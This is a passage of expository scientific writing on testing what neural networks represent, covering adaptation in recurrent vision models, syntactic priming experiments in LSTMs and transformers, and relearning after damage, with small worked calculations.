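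Both mechanisms can matter in the same network. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* (Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 36 people looked for a target in streams of pictures shown for as little as 13 milliseconds each. Only networks that used recurrent connections to carry information from one picture to the next matched human performance. Adding fatigue to such a network improved its recognition and let it predict people's responses on individual trials with fewer processing steps.

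But a model with fatigue can match neural data for other reasons. In *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence*, Varetti, Goldt and Piasini (2026) studied how long activity persists in four successive visual areas. In rat cortex, both the average response to a film and the random fluctuations around it change more slowly in later areas. They tried to reproduce these trends by modifying CORnet, a recurrent model of the visual system. All versions below include noise and a "leak", which carries part of each area's previous state forward.

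| Version | Feeds an area's last response back into it | Subtracts an adaptation state | Reproduces both trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal | No | No | Yes |

Adaptation is not needed to produce the two trends, because the minimal version reproduces both with neither feedback nor adaptation. The adaptive version also drops the direct feedback, so comparing it with the leaky version does not isolate the effect of adaptation. The choice of leak also helps produce the trends, because Varetti and colleagues set it by hand so that later areas retained more of their previous state.

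### Further training on one kind of sentence

Exposing a language model to P can change its weights if the experimenter continues training it on a few examples. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, used this method as an artificial version of *syntactic priming*, people's tendency to expect or reuse a sentence structure they have recently encountered.

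They studied 75 LSTMs, a type of recurrent language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The models had five sizes and had trained on 2, 10 or 20 million words. The test sentences had seven structures, five with a relative clause and two that joined two verbs with "and":

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country |
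| Reduced object relative | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country |
| Passive relative | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country |
| Reduced passive relative | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country |
| Active subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings |
| Coordination, two versions | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings |

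For each structure, the researchers trained a copy of each model on 20 sentences and tested it on 50 others of every structure. The training and test sentences shared function words, such as "that" and "by", and some modifiers, but almost no other words. The measure was *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, averaged over the sentence:

transfer from P to Q = (surprisal of Q before training on P) − (surprisal of Q afterwards)

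Sentences that were more surprising at the start improved more, whatever their structure, so the researchers used a regression to remove this effect.

Training on any of the seven structures helped the models more with new sentences of that structure than with sentences of the others. Training on one kind of relative clause also helped more with other kinds than with coordination. Transfer between two kinds of relative clause was greater when both were active or both passive, and when both included or both omitted "that". Prasad and colleagues concluded that the models organise these structures in a hierarchy much like the one linguists use.

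A short calculation shows what this kind of transfer measures. Let g_P and g_Q be the gradients of P's and Q's surprisal with respect to all the weights. One small training step on P, of size η, changes the weights by −η g_P, so

fall in Q's surprisal ≈ η (g_P · g_Q)

If g_P = (1, 0), g_Q = (0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1, a training step on P lowers P's surprisal by 0.1 and Q's by 0.06. The dot product adds up the contributions of every weight, so the total can be the same whether P and Q share one important weight or thousands of minor ones. For small steps, training on P also changes Q's surprisal by as much as training on Q changes P's. Transfer can come entirely from a weight that makes the word "that" more likely everywhere.

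Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with untrained models, whose only exposure to text was the 20 sentences, to test how much of the effect came from function words. The narrower groupings, such as sentences with the same type of relative clause, were more distinct in the trained models. But the broadest grouping, relative clauses against coordination, was no more distinct in trained models than in untrained ones, probably because every coordination sentence contains "and" and no relative-clause sentence does.

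Two other results weaken the case for abstract syntax. The groupings were less distinct in models trained on more text, and models that treated object relatives as more similar to other relatives were no better at choosing the right verb form after an object relative.

### Transfer without syntax

In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) objected that a model could pass this test without representing syntax. They repeated it with *n-gram models*, which predict each word from the few words before it (here, at most three). Such a model can learn that "that the" is common, but it can't represent a clause inside a sentence. The n-gram models still showed more transfer to the same structure than to different ones in six of the seven cases.

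In a second test, the researchers used the original LSTMs but scrambled the word order of the 20 training sentences, which removed the syntax but kept the words. Transfer to the same structure was again significantly greater in six of seven cases. They attribute this to similarities between the words. To keep the sentences plausible, each template accepts only certain nouns and verbs, and words that fit the same template probably occur in similar contexts in ordinary text.

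Neither control reproduced the full result. Transfer was much weaker in the n-gram models and somewhat weaker with scrambled sentences than with normal ones. The n-gram models separated coordination from relative clauses only after training on coordination, and the models given scrambled sentences did so only after training on relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta suggest that word order and word similarity together account for the original effect, but they didn't test a model that had both but lacked syntax.

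The scrambling control also removes syntax only from the exposure. The LSTMs had already been trained on normal text, so a scrambled sentence might still activate what they had learned about the structures in which its words usually appear. The two controls show that greater transfer within a structure isn't enough to establish that a network represents syntax, but they leave open whether these LSTMs do.

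### Repetition within a prompt

A language model can also respond to recent exposure while its weights stay fixed. If P and Q are in the same prompt, a transformer's attention heads can use information from P while the model processes Q. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) and a chapter of *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) apply this form of structural priming to language models to test how far the models represent structure separately from particular words.

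English has two common ways to describe a transfer: "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" and "The lawyer sent the client the letter". An experimenter can put either target after "The boy threw the ball to the dog" or "The boy threw the dog the ball". With invented log probabilities, the results might be:

| Prime | "…sent the letter to the client" | "…sent the client the letter" |
|---|---|---|
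| "…threw the ball to the dog" | −20 | −24 |
| "…threw the dog the ball" | −21 | −22 |

A matching prime raises the log probability of the version with "to" by 1 and that of the other version by 2. The sum, 3, measures the interaction between prime and target. It doesn't depend on the model's general preference for one target, because that preference is present after both primes. But a larger effect for one structure might only mean that the structure is rarer. In people, priming is stronger for less frequent constructions, according to *Structural Persistence in Language Models*.

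This design doesn't control for shared words, since the first prime and the first target both contain "to". An attention head that makes recently seen words more likely could produce the effect without representing structure. A better prime is one of Prasad and colleagues' examples, in which a chef "made some wonderful pasta for the guest". It has the same structure as the target with "to" but uses "for" instead. The experimenter also has to compare it with a prime that uses the same nouns and verb in the other order, so that similarity in meaning isn't mistaken for similarity in structure.

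Putting the prime in another language removes most of the remaining shared words. If a French sentence makes the matching English structure more likely, copying individual words is a poor explanation for the effect. But a multilingual model may represent translations of a word similarly, so the two sentences still have to differ in meaning. Ideally they should differ in word order too, because otherwise the model might be repeating a sequence of nouns, verbs and prepositions instead of a grammatical structure.

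Even a well-controlled priming effect doesn't identify the units responsible. To find them, the experimenter can ablate units singly and in pairs, using the priming effect as the output score Y.

### Relearning after damage

Exposure can also reveal what remains in a network after damage. The experimenter trains the network on many items, damages it, retrains it on some of the lost items and tests the others. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut described a related effect. When later learning had blurred a network's older associations, rehearsing a few of them brought back the rest.

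A single output that sums three weighted inputs is enough to show how this can happen. Item P uses inputs 1 and 2, item Q uses inputs 2 and 3, and the correct output for both is 1.

| Stage | Weights | Output for P | Output for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| After original training | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After damage to weight 2 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After retraining on P only | 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

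Retraining on P changes weights 1 and 2 equally, since P uses both. Q also uses weight 2, so it recovers half of what it lost without being retrained. If P and Q shared no inputs, Q would stay at 0.5.

Q's recovery doesn't show where the damage was. Suppose the damage had instead removed weights 1 and 3, leaving 0, 0.5 and 0. Both outputs would again fall to 0.5, and retraining on P would again raise Q to 0.75. But P and Q would have lost different weights, and the weight they share would be intact.

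The improvement on Q also does not prove that any memory of Q survived. A network that starts with all its weights at zero and learns only P ends with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which give an output of 0.5 for Q. That output is also halfway to the right answer, although the network had never learned Q. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison network that learns P without ever having learned Q. Arbitrary pairings, such as random names for objects, make the comparison easier because learning one pairing gives no general rule for guessing another.

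Retraining on one item can also worsen the output for another. If damage leaves the weights at 0, 0.5 and 1, P's output is too low at 0.5 and Q's is too high at 1.5. Correcting P then raises Q's output further, to 1.75. The effect on Q depends on how many weights the two items share and whether they need similar corrections.

None of this requires the units to interact. The output in this example is a plain sum, so I is zero for every pair of inputs. P and Q affect each other during retraining only because they share a weight.
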